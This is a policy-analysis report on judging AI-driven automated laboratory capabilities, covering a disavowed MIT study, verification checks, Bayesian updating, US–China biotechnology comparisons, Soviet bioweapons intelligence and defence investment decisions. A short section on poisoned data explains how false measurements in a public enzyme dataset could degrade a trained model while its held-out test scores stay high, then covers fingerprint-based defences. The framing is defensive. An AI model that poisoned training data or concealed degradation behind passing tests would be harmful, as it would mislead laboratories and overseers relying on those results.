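MIT had already begun a confidential review in early February. On 16 May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and David Autor, another MIT economist who had praised the work, added that nobody should rely on the findings. They worried that the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Only an author could request withdrawal, and the author had not done so, so MIT asked the preprint site to mark the paper as withdrawn.

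MIT cited privacy law in declining to disclose the outcome of the review, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what was wrong with the data. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* includes the case. Whatever the problem was, forecasters cannot use any of the figures.

The Congressional Research Service removed the study from its briefing on the day of MIT's statement. In the first version, it had told Congress that AI helped less experienced workers most in two studies and the most productive scientists in a third. After removing the third study, it reported only that less experienced workers gained more. Lagarde had also cited studies of business owners and investors, so her argument lost its evidence about scientists but still had some support.

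Someone who had expected a 10% gain from AI before reading the disavowed study, and raised the estimate to 30% afterwards, should go back to 10%, not to zero, because the disavowal did not show that AI fails to help scientists. The briefing, the speech and the newspaper articles all depended on the same data, so a forecaster should have counted them as one piece of evidence.

### Poisoned data

Both cases involved papers that people read, but a false dataset can do damage even if nobody reads it, because AI models are trained on it directly. Charles Fracchia warned the National Academies workshop about people deliberately poisoning biological datasets with fake data.

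If someone adds false measurements to a public collection of enzyme data, a model trained on it learns the wrong patterns and proposes worse designs. The model may still score well if its developers test it on a held-out part of the same collection, because the test answers are wrong in the same way. A laboratory using the model would then lose capability without a drop in its test results, and only experiments on new samples would reveal the loss.

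Unvalidated data can spread without malice. In *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, Dominy (2026) describes how an unvalidated open dataset entered the medical literature, warns that machine learning can amplify such errors, and recommends enforced records of where data come from.

Fracchia suggested borrowing protections from computer science, such as version control, secure networks and digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one measurement in the file changes the code, so users can tell whether their copy matches the original. A fingerprint can reveal tampering that happens after it is made, but it can't show that the original measurements were true.

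### What each check can catch

**Replication.** The best-known check is for a second team to repeat the experiment. If another laboratory had repeated the A-Lab's work with the same recipes and software, it would probably have made the same powders and misidentified them in the same way. The critics found the problem by analysing the existing measurements differently. A replication is therefore most convincing when the second team also uses its own method of measurement or analysis.

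**Raw data and machine logs.** Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the A-Lab's measurements from published graphs. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots marking the data, so they recovered the data by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference between data and curve. They acknowledge that the results were lower in quality than the original data. The original files would have made their analysis quicker and harder to dispute.

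Logs show what published results leave out, including failed attempts and human help like that given to GPT-5 at Ginkgo. The A-Lab's log of recipes, for example, shows that about 70% of individual attempts failed, even though most targets eventually succeeded. Such checks should be easiest at cloud laboratories, which already keep unusually complete records and, as Kleinbaum pointed out at the workshop, can quickly repeat an experiment. An outsider still has to trust whoever keeps the log. The equivalent check for the MIT paper would have been to confirm with the company that the trial had taken place.

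An independent organisation can choose the task and run the equipment itself, which stops the developer from picking a favourable case. It can also include samples that only the testers can identify. A few known disordered compounds among the A-Lab's targets would have shown whether its software could recognise them. The National Academies committee on defence biotechnology recommended testing biological products head-to-head against existing ones, partly because overstated claims can make users lose trust in a whole field. Independent testing takes time and money, and a foreign rival won't usually agree to it.

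**Automated assessment.** No government has enough experts to examine every relevant paper, so US agencies have funded software to help. In the 2010s, IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) programme. Its teams built tools that searched papers and patents for signs of an emerging technology and gave analysts the supporting evidence. Researchers at Columbia University found that the full text of papers predicted the later importance of a technical term better than catalogue information did. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, later began the Scientific Feasibility (SciFy) programme, which aims to judge by computer whether a scientific claim is feasible.

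These aims differ from checking whether a claim is true. A tool that looks for emerging topics might well have highlighted the MIT paper, because so many people were discussing it. A feasibility tool could have passed both papers, because robots can make dozens of powders in 17 days and leading economists found a 44% gain believable. Such software is better suited to sorting thousands of papers and sending the doubtful or important ones to people.

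Claims about AI models are even harder to check on a computer when the output is biological. The National Academies committee notes that tests of a model before release can miss real dangers or report false ones. It also notes that people cannot judge a biological design by looking at it, as they might a paragraph or a picture. Checking a design may require making it in a wet lab.

### How far one claim should move an estimate

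Bayes' rule gives a way to combine an earlier estimate with new evidence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain laboratory can reliably design and produce a new enzyme within a week. If it can, the chance that it will publish a claim to that effect is 0.8. If it can't, there is still a 0.3 chance of such a claim, because of error, hype or fraud. The laboratory publishes the claim. The new probability is

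(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 40%.

An independent team then tries to replicate the result. A real capability has a 90% chance of passing, since even good methods sometimes fail in a new place, and a false claim has a 10% chance. The replication succeeds, and the estimated probability that the capability is real rises to 86%. The reasoning is easier to see with 1,000 such laboratories.

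| | Have the capability | Lack it | Share that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratories | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those that publish a claim | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Those that also pass a replication | 144 | 24 | 86% |

The claim doubles the analyst's estimate, but it is still more likely to be false than true. Incapable laboratories outnumber capable ones four to one at the start, so even a modest rate of false claims produces more false claims than true ones. If the replication had failed, the estimate would have dropped to 7% (16 of 232).

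The result depends heavily on how independent the replication is. Suppose the second team uses the same faulty analysis software, so a false claim passes with probability 0.7 instead of 0.1. A successful replication then raises the estimate only from 40% to 46%.

Counting one claim several times inflates the estimate. An analyst who treats a newspaper article and an official briefing repeating the claim as independent evidence would raise the estimate from 40% to 64% and then to 83%, almost as high as after a genuine replication, without learning anything new. False claims may also become more common as AI makes papers easier to produce. If the chance that an incapable laboratory makes the claim rose from 0.3 to 0.6, publication would raise the estimate only to 25%, instead of 40%.

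In practice, analysts have to estimate these probabilities, and they may disagree. Past cases offer some guidance. For example, analysts can count how often claims of a certain type later held up under independent checks. If they write down their estimates, they can at least see whether they disagree about the laboratory or about how far to trust its publications.

### When a laboratory publishes nothing

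The absence of a claim is also evidence. In the same example, a capable laboratory makes no claim with probability 0.2, and an incapable one with probability 0.7. If no claim appears, the estimated probability that the laboratory is capable falls from 20% to about 7%.

But this assumes that the laboratory is free to publish. Suppose there is some chance that a rule forbids it from publishing any results. The laboratory then always stays silent if the rule applies, and behaves as before if it doesn't.

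| Chance that a secrecy rule applies | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 100% | 20% |

With an even chance of secrecy, the capable laboratory is silent with probability 0.6 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) and the incapable one with probability 0.85 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7). Silence then lowers the estimate from 20% to 15%, a drop of 5 percentage points instead of 13. If secrecy is certain, silence provides no information and the estimate stays at 20%. Searching more journals won't improve it, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as equipment purchases or staff movements.

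If secrecy applies mainly to successes, silence can even become evidence of capability. Suppose a government lets its laboratories publish ordinary work but classifies most breakthroughs, so that a capable laboratory announces its result with a probability of only 0.1. It then stays silent with probability 0.9, compared with 0.7 for an incapable laboratory, and silence raises the estimated probability that the laboratory is capable from 20% to 24%. That change is small, but sudden silence from a group that used to publish regularly can be much more revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

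## Comparing one country's capability with another's

Analysts can visit their own country's laboratories and read the machine logs, but they know a rival's laboratories mainly through papers, purchases and announcements. Flyorov had a similar problem when he had to infer the American bomb project from missing articles. Any uncertainty about the rival's capability makes the gap uncertain too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government's laboratories take 40 days to produce a countermeasure, and its analysts think a rival's take between 20 and 60. The government could be anywhere from 20 days behind to 20 days ahead, and studying its own laboratories more closely won't narrow that range.

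Unlike a natural outbreak, a rival also makes choices. If it learns that a government has improved its laboratories, it can copy the improvement, buy the company behind it or spend its money on something else. It may also have had different goals from the start.

### What the usual indicators miss

Analysts usually begin with things they can count.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it misses |
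|---|---|---|
| Papers | Where researchers are active and whose work others use | Secret and commercial work, and the ability to manufacture |
| Patents | Inventions that someone thought worth protecting | Trade secrets, and how many patents nobody uses |
| Investment | A government's or industry's priorities | Waste, price differences, and the years before results appear |
| Equipment | The most that laboratories could do | Whether the machines run, and who can repair them |
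| Trained people | The ability to adopt new methods and solve problems | How skilled they are, and whether they will stay |
| Demonstrated systems | That a team did something at least once | Failed attempts, reliability, and systems kept secret |

A country can lead research on a technology without making the best products. China published about 70% of the world's most influential research on advanced aircraft engines in 2023, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. Yet Chinese engines still don't match the best American and European ones in performance, reliability or durability, as the technology analyst David Lin points out in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025). The defence publisher Janes (2024) describes numerous delays to China's military engines and a reliance on Russia that might ease over the coming decade.

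China was in the opposite position in medicines for decades. *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), describes how Chinese companies made generic drugs at large scale while American and European companies introduced most of the new ones. A comparison would have put China well ahead or well behind depending on whether it counted factories or inventions.

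Investment figures need similar care. The staff paper reports that by 2020 Chinese officials had set up more than 1,500 public-private investment funds with a combined target of $1.55 trillion. Over the past decade, these funds put almost $1 trillion into strategic industries of all kinds, so using the target would overstate spending by more than half. But a dollar can buy more research in China. *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* (Zhang, 2023) reports that Chinese researchers, except for top scientists, generally cost less than the average in developed countries.

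### Net assessment

A net assessment compares rivals' strengths and weaknesses as they would interact, instead of totalling each side's assets. The US Department of Defense created an office for this in 1973 under Andrew Marshall, who ran it until 2015. One of Marshall's best-known arguments was that American bombers led the Soviet Union, which had very long borders and a deep fear of air attack, to spend enormous sums on radars, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. That money could otherwise have paid for weapons that threatened the United States more. A simple count of weapons would miss this effect and show only that the bombers added little to a force that already had thousands of missile warheads.

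To apply the method to biology, an analyst would choose a task and compare the two countries at every step. In an invented example, Country A has better AI and designs vaccines faster, but Country B has bigger factories.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to design a vaccine | 10 days | 30 days |
| Doses made per day | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| First 50,000 doses ready after | 20 days | 32 days |
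| First 500,000 doses ready after | 110 days | 50 days |

Country A is ahead at protecting a deployed force, and Country B at protecting a large city. An index that averaged design and manufacturing into one score would hide this difference. It would also raise Country A's score for halving its design time, even though that would bring the 500,000th dose forward by only five days.

The two countries may also be able to interfere with each other. Suppose Country A buys an essential ingredient from Country B and keeps enough for 40 days of production. Country B can limit Country A to 200,000 doses by ending exports. Country A would then gain more from a larger stockpile or a second supplier than from any improvement in its AI.

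### The commission's three-year warning

*Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, NSCEB's main report to Congress, concluded in April 2025 that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States had three years to act. A little over a year earlier, the commission had judged that the United States was still ahead. By April 2025 it believed the country was falling behind in key areas, although the report still credits the United States with the global lead "for now".

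The commissioners drew on two years of research, including classified material and interviews with more than 1,800 people. Their published evidence covers several stages between research and sale:

- Chinese companies launched 3% of clinical trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023.
- The market value of Chinese biotechnology companies grew 100-fold between 2016 and 2021, to $300 billion.
- In synthetic biology, the engineering of living things for useful purposes, Americans wrote 45% of the most-cited papers in 2010 and Chinese researchers 13%. By 2023 the Chinese share was 60% and the American share 7%.
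- In a 2024 survey by an industry group, 79% of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for at least some of their manufacturing.

The survey is the most useful of these for a net assessment because it concerns what one country could do to the other. But a company that buys one minor component from China counts the same as one that buys everything there, so the 79% doesn't show how many medicines would run out or how soon. In the report's import figures, China's share is up to 90% for some common medicines, such as ibuprofen, but no more than 28% of all imported active ingredients. Both figures may be right, so a planner would need the one for the particular drug.

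The commission made 49 recommendations, and its main one was to spend at least $15 billion over five years to attract more private money into American biotechnology. Some of the others were meant to speed up American progress, such as creating a coordination office in the White House, a network of plants where companies could scale up production, and a network of cloud laboratories for researchers. Others were meant to slow China down, such as restricting American investment there and barring some government contractors from using certain Chinese suppliers. To improve comparisons between countries, the commission proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis, more intelligence work on rivals' biotechnology, and war games that include biotechnology. By January 2026, according to NSCEB, 21 provisions reflecting its recommendations had become law.

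"Leadership in biotechnology" is too broad to be a capability in the sense used here, because it doesn't specify a task. ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* similarly criticizes the discussion for lumping research together with regulation, and pharmaceuticals with agriculture. A broad measure can also produce a different ranking from a narrow one. OODA Loop reports that a 2025 index from Harvard's Belfer Center still put the United States narrowly first in biotechnology.

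The three-year deadline was the commission's judgement, and the commission finished its assessment before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). The economist Josh Lerner told Fortune (2026) that the consequences of such cuts may not appear for years or even decades. Counts of papers and products may therefore not yet reflect them.

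In December 2025 the commission's staff wrote that the window was closing far faster than expected. Their most striking evidence was that Chinese companies' share of large drug-licensing deals, those with at least $50 million paid up front, had risen from 5% in 2022 to 42% in the first quarter of 2025. Because foreign companies spent their own money on these drugs, the deals are better evidence of quality than papers or announcements. But the 42% figure covers a single quarter, and licensing deals are weak evidence about automated laboratories.

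### Counting the most-cited papers

The commission took its synthetic biology figures from ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, so on this point the two count as one piece of evidence.

To produce its rankings, ASPI searches a large database of publications for papers on each technology and keeps the 10% that other researchers cite most. It divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors and assigns each share to the country where the author works. A paper with three authors in China and one in the United States gives China 0.75 and the United States 0.25. ASPI then adds up five years of results.

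In the 2026 update of ASPI's tracker, China came first in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier. It had newly overtaken the United States in genetic engineering. ASPI also rated 41 technologies as at high risk of a Chinese monopoly, meaning China publishes more than three times as much influential research as the next country and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. The rating doesn't measure control of supply, despite the word "monopoly". ASPI describes the tracker as a guide to research effort and future strength, not to a country's current level.

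Critics have concentrated on the citations. Researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which helps a country with very many researchers. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found in *Paper Tiger?* that this home bias was stronger in China than in any other major country. After they adjusted for it, China ranked fourth in science overall, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. In synthetic biology, ASPI's 2024 edition had China publishing nearly five times as much influential research as the United States. Home bias probably exaggerates that lead, but the adjusted ranking can't show by how much because it doesn't cover synthetic biology separately.

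The choice of papers and years can change which country ranks first. *Synthetic Biology*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), counts all papers in the field from 2012 to 2023 and puts the United States ahead by 20,306 to 13,122. These totals include rarely cited papers and give the early years, when the United States was stronger, as much weight as the recent ones. A planner interested in the next decade should prefer the recent figures, but the longer period is useful for assessing accumulated experience.

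Zhang raises the more basic objection that research output is a poor measure of the ability to innovate. Zhang reports that less than 4% of the research from Chinese universities has led to new capabilities in industry, a much lower share than in most industrial countries. Zhang was writing in 2023, however, before the rise in licensing deals.

ASPI and others count papers partly because data on papers are available. In 2022 Congress called for a national technology strategy, and the National Science Foundation funded a one-year pilot, the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, to find out how analysts could inform it. The network's *Securing America's Future* (2023) reports that data on the world's production capabilities "currently don't exist", and that few researchers study the subject rigorously as a result. The network proposed a permanent unit that would combine large-scale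 computer analysis with the knowledge of specialists in each field.

The pilot also found that China had the largest share of papers that start a new line of research, contrary to the belief that China publishes more but the United States has the original ideas. The researchers called this an initial measure that needed checking field by field. They also found that American and Chinese scientists collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, and that both countries would produce substantially less science if the collaboration ended. Proposals to slow a rival by cutting those ties should therefore account for the losses to both countries.

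### Automated laboratories in the two countries

Two of the Chinese systems that drew attention in 2026 are in Shanghai: AutoDNA, in which AI agents write the robots' instructions, and the laboratory without human operators that opened in July. The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, a Fudan University affiliate, built the laboratory and had already tested it on biomedicine, energy materials and formulations, according to Lin. Its developers say they can reuse its main modules for different kinds of research. If so, that would matter more than the absence of staff, since most automated laboratories have shown only a narrow range of work.

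The American counterparts include Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, where GPT-5 directed the protein experiments, and the Illinois platform that improved phytase. The Chinese and American laboratories did different tasks under different conditions, so their published results can't show which country is ahead.

A planner could get a better answer by having a domestic laboratory try to reproduce a rival's published result. For example, an American team could use AutoDNA's published code and data to try to store and recover the same 46-byte sentence, and record the time, failures and human help involved. That would give a measured comparison on one task, although the Americans would have the advantage of knowing that it can be done.

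At the commission's request, a National Academies committee proposed a larger US project called BioCATALYST, a national network of laboratories combining AI, biology and automation. AFCEA's *Biotechnology Commission Recommends Rapid Research and Development Investment* gives the committee's estimate that full-scale automated experiments would take six to seven years and a mature network eight to ten. If work began in January 2027, the experiments would start in 2033 or later, long after the commission's three years end.

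Chinese institutions may build laboratories faster. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told The Washington Times (2025) that a colleague in China had created a national biotechnology laboratory from nothing in six years, and that it now employs more than 2,500 people. But this is one anecdote about an unusually successful project.

The evidence on manufacturing is firmer. SCSP describes American shortages of the mid-sized fermentation tanks that companies need to move a process from the laboratory to the factory. NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026) reports that a Pentagon-backed programme had announced three plants for this purpose by June, none yet operating, while China had announced partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants. The comparison doesn't include the number of Chinese plants in operation, so it partly measures Chinese plans against American results. Even so, the comparison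 and the dependence on Chinese contractors suggest that China is better placed to produce large quantities of a new biological product, an advantage that a faster American design laboratory would do little to reduce.

### What the West missed in the Soviet Union

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a hard test for all these indicators. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Its leaders then secretly expanded their programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, and did make some. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height.

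Published papers would have misled analysts about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, had suppressed genetics for years, and Soviet molecular biology still trailed the West's in the 1970s. The most sensitive work was never published. Equipment was also ambiguous evidence, because a vaccine factory can look much like a biological weapons factory, particularly from a satellite. Western intelligence agencies also had very few sources inside the programme.

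American officials suspected that a military laboratory had caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. In the 1980s the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. One of them, Matthew Meselson of Harvard, later led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. But Western analysts had badly underestimated the programme's size and Biopreparat's part in it. They learned much of this only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

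One reason for the error was mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons as you do. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought a country with nuclear weapons didn't need them. Many people in the West supposed that Soviet leaders had come to the same conclusion. Soviet officials made the same mistake and assumed that the Americans had secretly carried on. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and later said he had found no sign of a programme.

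Retrospective estimates of capability can also be wrong. NSCEB's 2025 report states that by 1987 the Soviet programme was producing more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year. According to Alibek, factories were ready to begin mass production if war approached, so the figure is better read as capacity than as output. An assessment of an automated laboratory should also distinguish what the laboratory could produce from what it is producing, since new software could change its work much faster than Soviet managers could convert a factory.

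Analysts can guard against mirror-imaging by starting from the rival's own plans. According to NSCEB's comparison, the Chinese government gave companies incentives in 2023 to make 32 widely useful molecules at home, as part of an effort to end dependence on foreign suppliers. An American analyst who assumes that Chinese planners mainly want the most autonomous laboratory may watch the wrong indicator. Public plans can also conceal things, as Biopreparat's did, so analysts need to check them against what the rival builds and buys. But almost every advanced biology laboratory could do military work, so a civilian laboratory's ability to do it isn't evidence that anyone intends it to.

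### The missile gap

Some critics think that talk of gaps does more harm than good, because it feeds rivalry and military budgets. Their best precedent is the missile gap. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The following year, the US government estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for high figures, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was lower still, and the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

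Similar incentives can bias assessments of biology. The introduction to *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht 2018), a collection of essays on technology and security, describes Wes Spain's argument that people and institutions have incentives to exaggerate some threats and ignore others, with biological threats as a main example. Congress asked NSCEB how to preserve American dominance, so NSCEB was unlikely to find that nothing needed to change. Zhang worries that ASPI's recommendations could help split the world's researchers into hostile camps, and notes that ASPI receives some of its money from the Australian government. These are good reasons to check the figures, though they don't show that the figures are wrong.

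Those who favour comparison reply that governments that refuse to compare risk being surprised, as the Soviet biological programme shows. The missile gap also partly supports their view, because better comparison corrected the exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles. From August 1960, American satellites photographed Soviet territory and did not find the missiles those estimates had predicted. Without the photographs, the estimates could have lasted much longer.

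Much of the original error came from treating what the Soviet Union could build as what it would build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this by boasting about missile production, and American analysts had little evidence to contradict him. A comparison of laboratories can avoid this mistake by giving three separate figures: what the rival has now, what it could have by a certain date with maximum effort, and what it will probably have by then. For AutoDNA, the first would be one working system in Shanghai, the second would depend on how quickly China could buy instruments and train staff for more systems, and the third would be a forecast with a probability attached.

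## From forecast to defence decision

Two ministers can both accept a forecast that puts the chance of a capability gap at 30% and still disagree about whether to spend money on closing it or wait. To decide, a government has to compare the cost of preparing unnecessarily with the harm it would suffer if the gap opened and it was unprepared.

### A $200 million programme

The numbers in this example are invented. A programme of automated laboratories costs $200 million. If a capability gap opens in the next five years, the programme will prevent $750 million of losses, such as lost working days and emergency purchases abroad. Otherwise, it will prevent none.

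| | Gap opens | No gap opens |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | $200 million spent | $200 million spent |
| Don't invest | $750 million lost | No cost |

If the probability of a gap is p, the programme averts p × $750 million on average. It costs $200 million, so it pays for itself when p is above about 27% (200 ÷ 750). At 30%, it averts $225 million on average, a net gain of $25 million.

There is still a 70% chance that the government will spend $200 million and see no gap, and critics will then call the money wasted. But the decision would have been reasonable, just as buying fire insurance is reasonable even if there is no fire that year.

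The threshold also depends on the other figures. If it could avert only half the loss, a gap would have to be at least 53% likely to justify the programme. If the laboratories also did $50 million of useful work whether or not a gap opened, a 20% likelihood would be enough. Planners may gain more from checking these figures than from asking forecasters to decide between 28% and 32%.

If the planners could find out for certain, before spending anything, whether a gap would open, they would invest only in the 30% of cases where it did. They would gain $550 million each time, an average of $165 million across all cases. That is $140 million more than they can expect without the answer, so no study or forecast could be worth more than that to them.

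Real studies give less certain results. A pilot project might be right 80% of the time, whether or not a gap is coming. If the planners invest only after a positive result, their average gain is $104 million (0.24 × 750 − 0.38 × 200), so the pilot is worth up to $79 million. But if waiting for the result delayed the programme so much that it averted only $500 million, the average gain would fall to $44 million and the pilot would lose most of its value, leaving it worth at most $19 million.

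Better information is also worth most when the probability is close to the threshold. A perfect answer would be worth only about $28 million at 5% and $20 million at 90%, because even without it the planners would almost certainly be right to do nothing in the first case and to invest in the second.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does a similar calculation with real estimates. It assumes that AI would enable an additional 10% of all science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion. A safeguard that removed 1% of that added risk would be worth about $1 billion a year.

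Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and arrived at similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain. The $100 billion figure also applies only if AI gives that much help, so a planner has to multiply it by the chance that AI does. The Active Site trial, which is evidence about that chance, found no detectable rise in the share of beginners who completed its core tasks.

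### When nobody trusts the probability

The middle half of the Active Site panel's estimates of outbreak risk covered a 200-fold range. When estimates differ this much, few of the panel believe the average. In the invented example, an adviser who puts the chance of a gap at 15% would reject the $200 million programme, while one who puts it at 60% would approve it.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed, starts with a proposed plan rather than estimates of probability. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails badly, revise it to cope with them and test it again. The aim is a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

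A small version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the government could also start with a $50 million programme and expand it for another $170 million if a gap began to open. The expansion would finish in time if the gap opened slowly, but if it opened quickly, the country would lose $100 million before the expansion was finished. The table gives the total of spending and losses in millions of dollars, again with invented figures.

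| Plan | No gap | Gap opens slowly | Gap opens quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Full programme now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Small programme that can expand | 50 | 220 | 320 |

Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that occurs. Doing nothing could cost up to $550 million more than the best plan, and the full programme up to $200 million more. The small programme could cost up to $120 million more, if the gap opens quickly.

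The small programme's worst regret would still exceed that of the full programme if a very fast change caused more than $180 million of losses before the expansion was ready. The planners can now narrow their study to how much warning they would get.

The small programme also makes the disputed probability less important. If slow and fast gaps are equally likely, this programme has the lowest average cost whenever the probability of a gap is between about 9% and 68%. The advisers who estimated 15% and 60% can therefore support the same plan without resolving their disagreement.

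Robust planning still requires judgement, because someone has to choose which futures to consider. A contractor who wants the full programme could add several in which the gap opens within months, and a finance ministry could leave them all out. Planners also can't ignore probability completely. If they have good reason to put the chance of a gap at 2%, they should not buy even the small programme merely because it limits regret.

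### Assumptions and signposts

The small programme works only if somebody notices in time that a gap is opening. Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, is a way to organise the monitoring. Planners list the assumptions their plan relies on and pick out those that could fail during its lifetime. For each one they choose a signpost, an observable event that would show the assumption had begun to fail. They also decide what they can do now to keep the assumption true, and how to prepare in case it fails anyway.

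Here are three possible signposts for automated laboratories. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Assumption in the plan | Signpost | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| An advanced automated laboratory is hard to copy | A second team, using different robots and no help from the developers, repeats a published run of at least 1,000 operations within 60 days | Assume that rivals can copy published systems, and expand the domestic programme |
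| Work with living cells needs skilled staff on site | A laboratory grows and tests mammalian cells for 30 days with no human help except restocking, and releases the full log | Bring forward forecasts for cell-based work, and review customer checks at cloud laboratories |
| People have to catch the machines' mistakes | In three blind tests in a row, a laboratory's own software detects at least 95% of failed experiments | Plan for laboratories that run many cycles without a scientist's review |

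Evidence on the first and third may come from new US robotics projects. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026), a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory will develop tests that other laboratories can rerun independently. One at Brookhaven will build a verified "failure atlas" and judge both whether the robot has completed its movements and whether the experiment has produced a valid result. The distinction matters because the A-Lab's robots worked well while its software misidentified some of the powders.

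A signpost has to appear early enough to leave time for the whole response. A National Academies committee allowed six to seven years to reach full-scale automated experiments at its proposed national network, far longer than the warning any of these three signposts is likely to give. Planners who rely on signposts therefore have to begin the slowest work, such as training staff and finding a site, before any signpost appears.

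All three signposts also depend on a laboratory publishing its results. A rival that keeps its best work secret could reach every one of them without being noticed, so planners also need signposts based on equipment orders, construction or recruitment. It helps to name the official who will check each signpost and the date of each check. Otherwise the event may occur without anyone acting on it.

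### BioCATALYST and its test beds

BioCATALYST, the network that the committee proposed in 2025, would include something like the pilot project in the investment example. The National Academies recommended that the Department of Defense have the network set up pilot test beds, where people from companies, universities and military laboratories would try out biological products alongside the people who might eventually use them.

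The test beds would help users work out requirements for needs that nobody had defined in advance. They would also show whether a biological product beats the existing one in realistic use, whether people can operate it, and whether a company could sell it. For example, a test of an algae-based cement could reveal that soldiers care more about how quickly it sets than about its final strength. The committee wants the tests to take account of trends in AI and automated experiments, so that the requirements reflect what laboratories may soon be able to do.

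The committee also cited research by the sociologist Everett Rogers to support its preference for trials. Rogers found that people more readily adopt a new technology when it has a clear advantage, fits how they already work, is simple to understand, can be tried first and gives visible results. An officer gets most of this from a side-by-side trial but little from a written forecast.

A successful trial still needs someone to pay for the next stage. The committee therefore recommended a formal process for handing research over to government agencies or companies, with the future owner involved as early as possible in product development. This would probably prevent some wasted work, but an agency that joins early may steer researchers towards a slightly better version of what it already buys and away from an invention that would change how it operates.

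### The Genesis Mission and its review of robotic laboratories

A larger federal effort began on 24 November 2025, when the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. The order required the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform of computers, data, AI models and tools for automated experiments. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, noted that the platform resembles the shared research infrastructure that the biotechnology commission had requested.

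The order also gave the secretary 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review which robotic laboratories and production facilities at federal research sites could carry out experiments directed by AI, and what technical and operating standards they would need. A good review would give planners a national baseline for calculating a capability gap. But the order did not tell the secretary to publish the review, and the required annual progress report goes to the President.

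The public decisions that followed were mostly about money. On the day the review was due, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments from more than 15 agencies, and the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. In October the department chose the four robotics test beds, including those at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven, but its description of them does not mention the review. The Vanguard USA's *DOE taps 4 national labs for $30M robotics testbeds* reports that the department opened the competition in May and stopped accepting proposals on 24 July, two days after the review's deadline. The department had therefore probably decided what it wanted from the test beds before the review was complete.

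Most automated laboratory systems in the published evidence have worked only where their developers built them, and the test beds do address this weakness. The department favoured projects that would show robots' skills transferring between instruments or laboratories, and it expects the teams to release software, benchmark tasks and records of how they produced their data. The four projects serve science in general. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science* describes OPAL, a biology network of four laboratories that will give scientists remote access to automated equipment. OPAL includes a new platform for studying microbes that live without oxygen, some of which make industrial chemicals and fuels.

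Funding for robotics is small and uncertain. Planned funding for the four test beds totals $30 million, equal to less than 1% of the commitments announced in July. Only $2 million of that is for fiscal 2026, and Congress has yet to provide the rest. When the order appeared, the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a president can use such an order to assign tasks but not to create new funding or legal authority.

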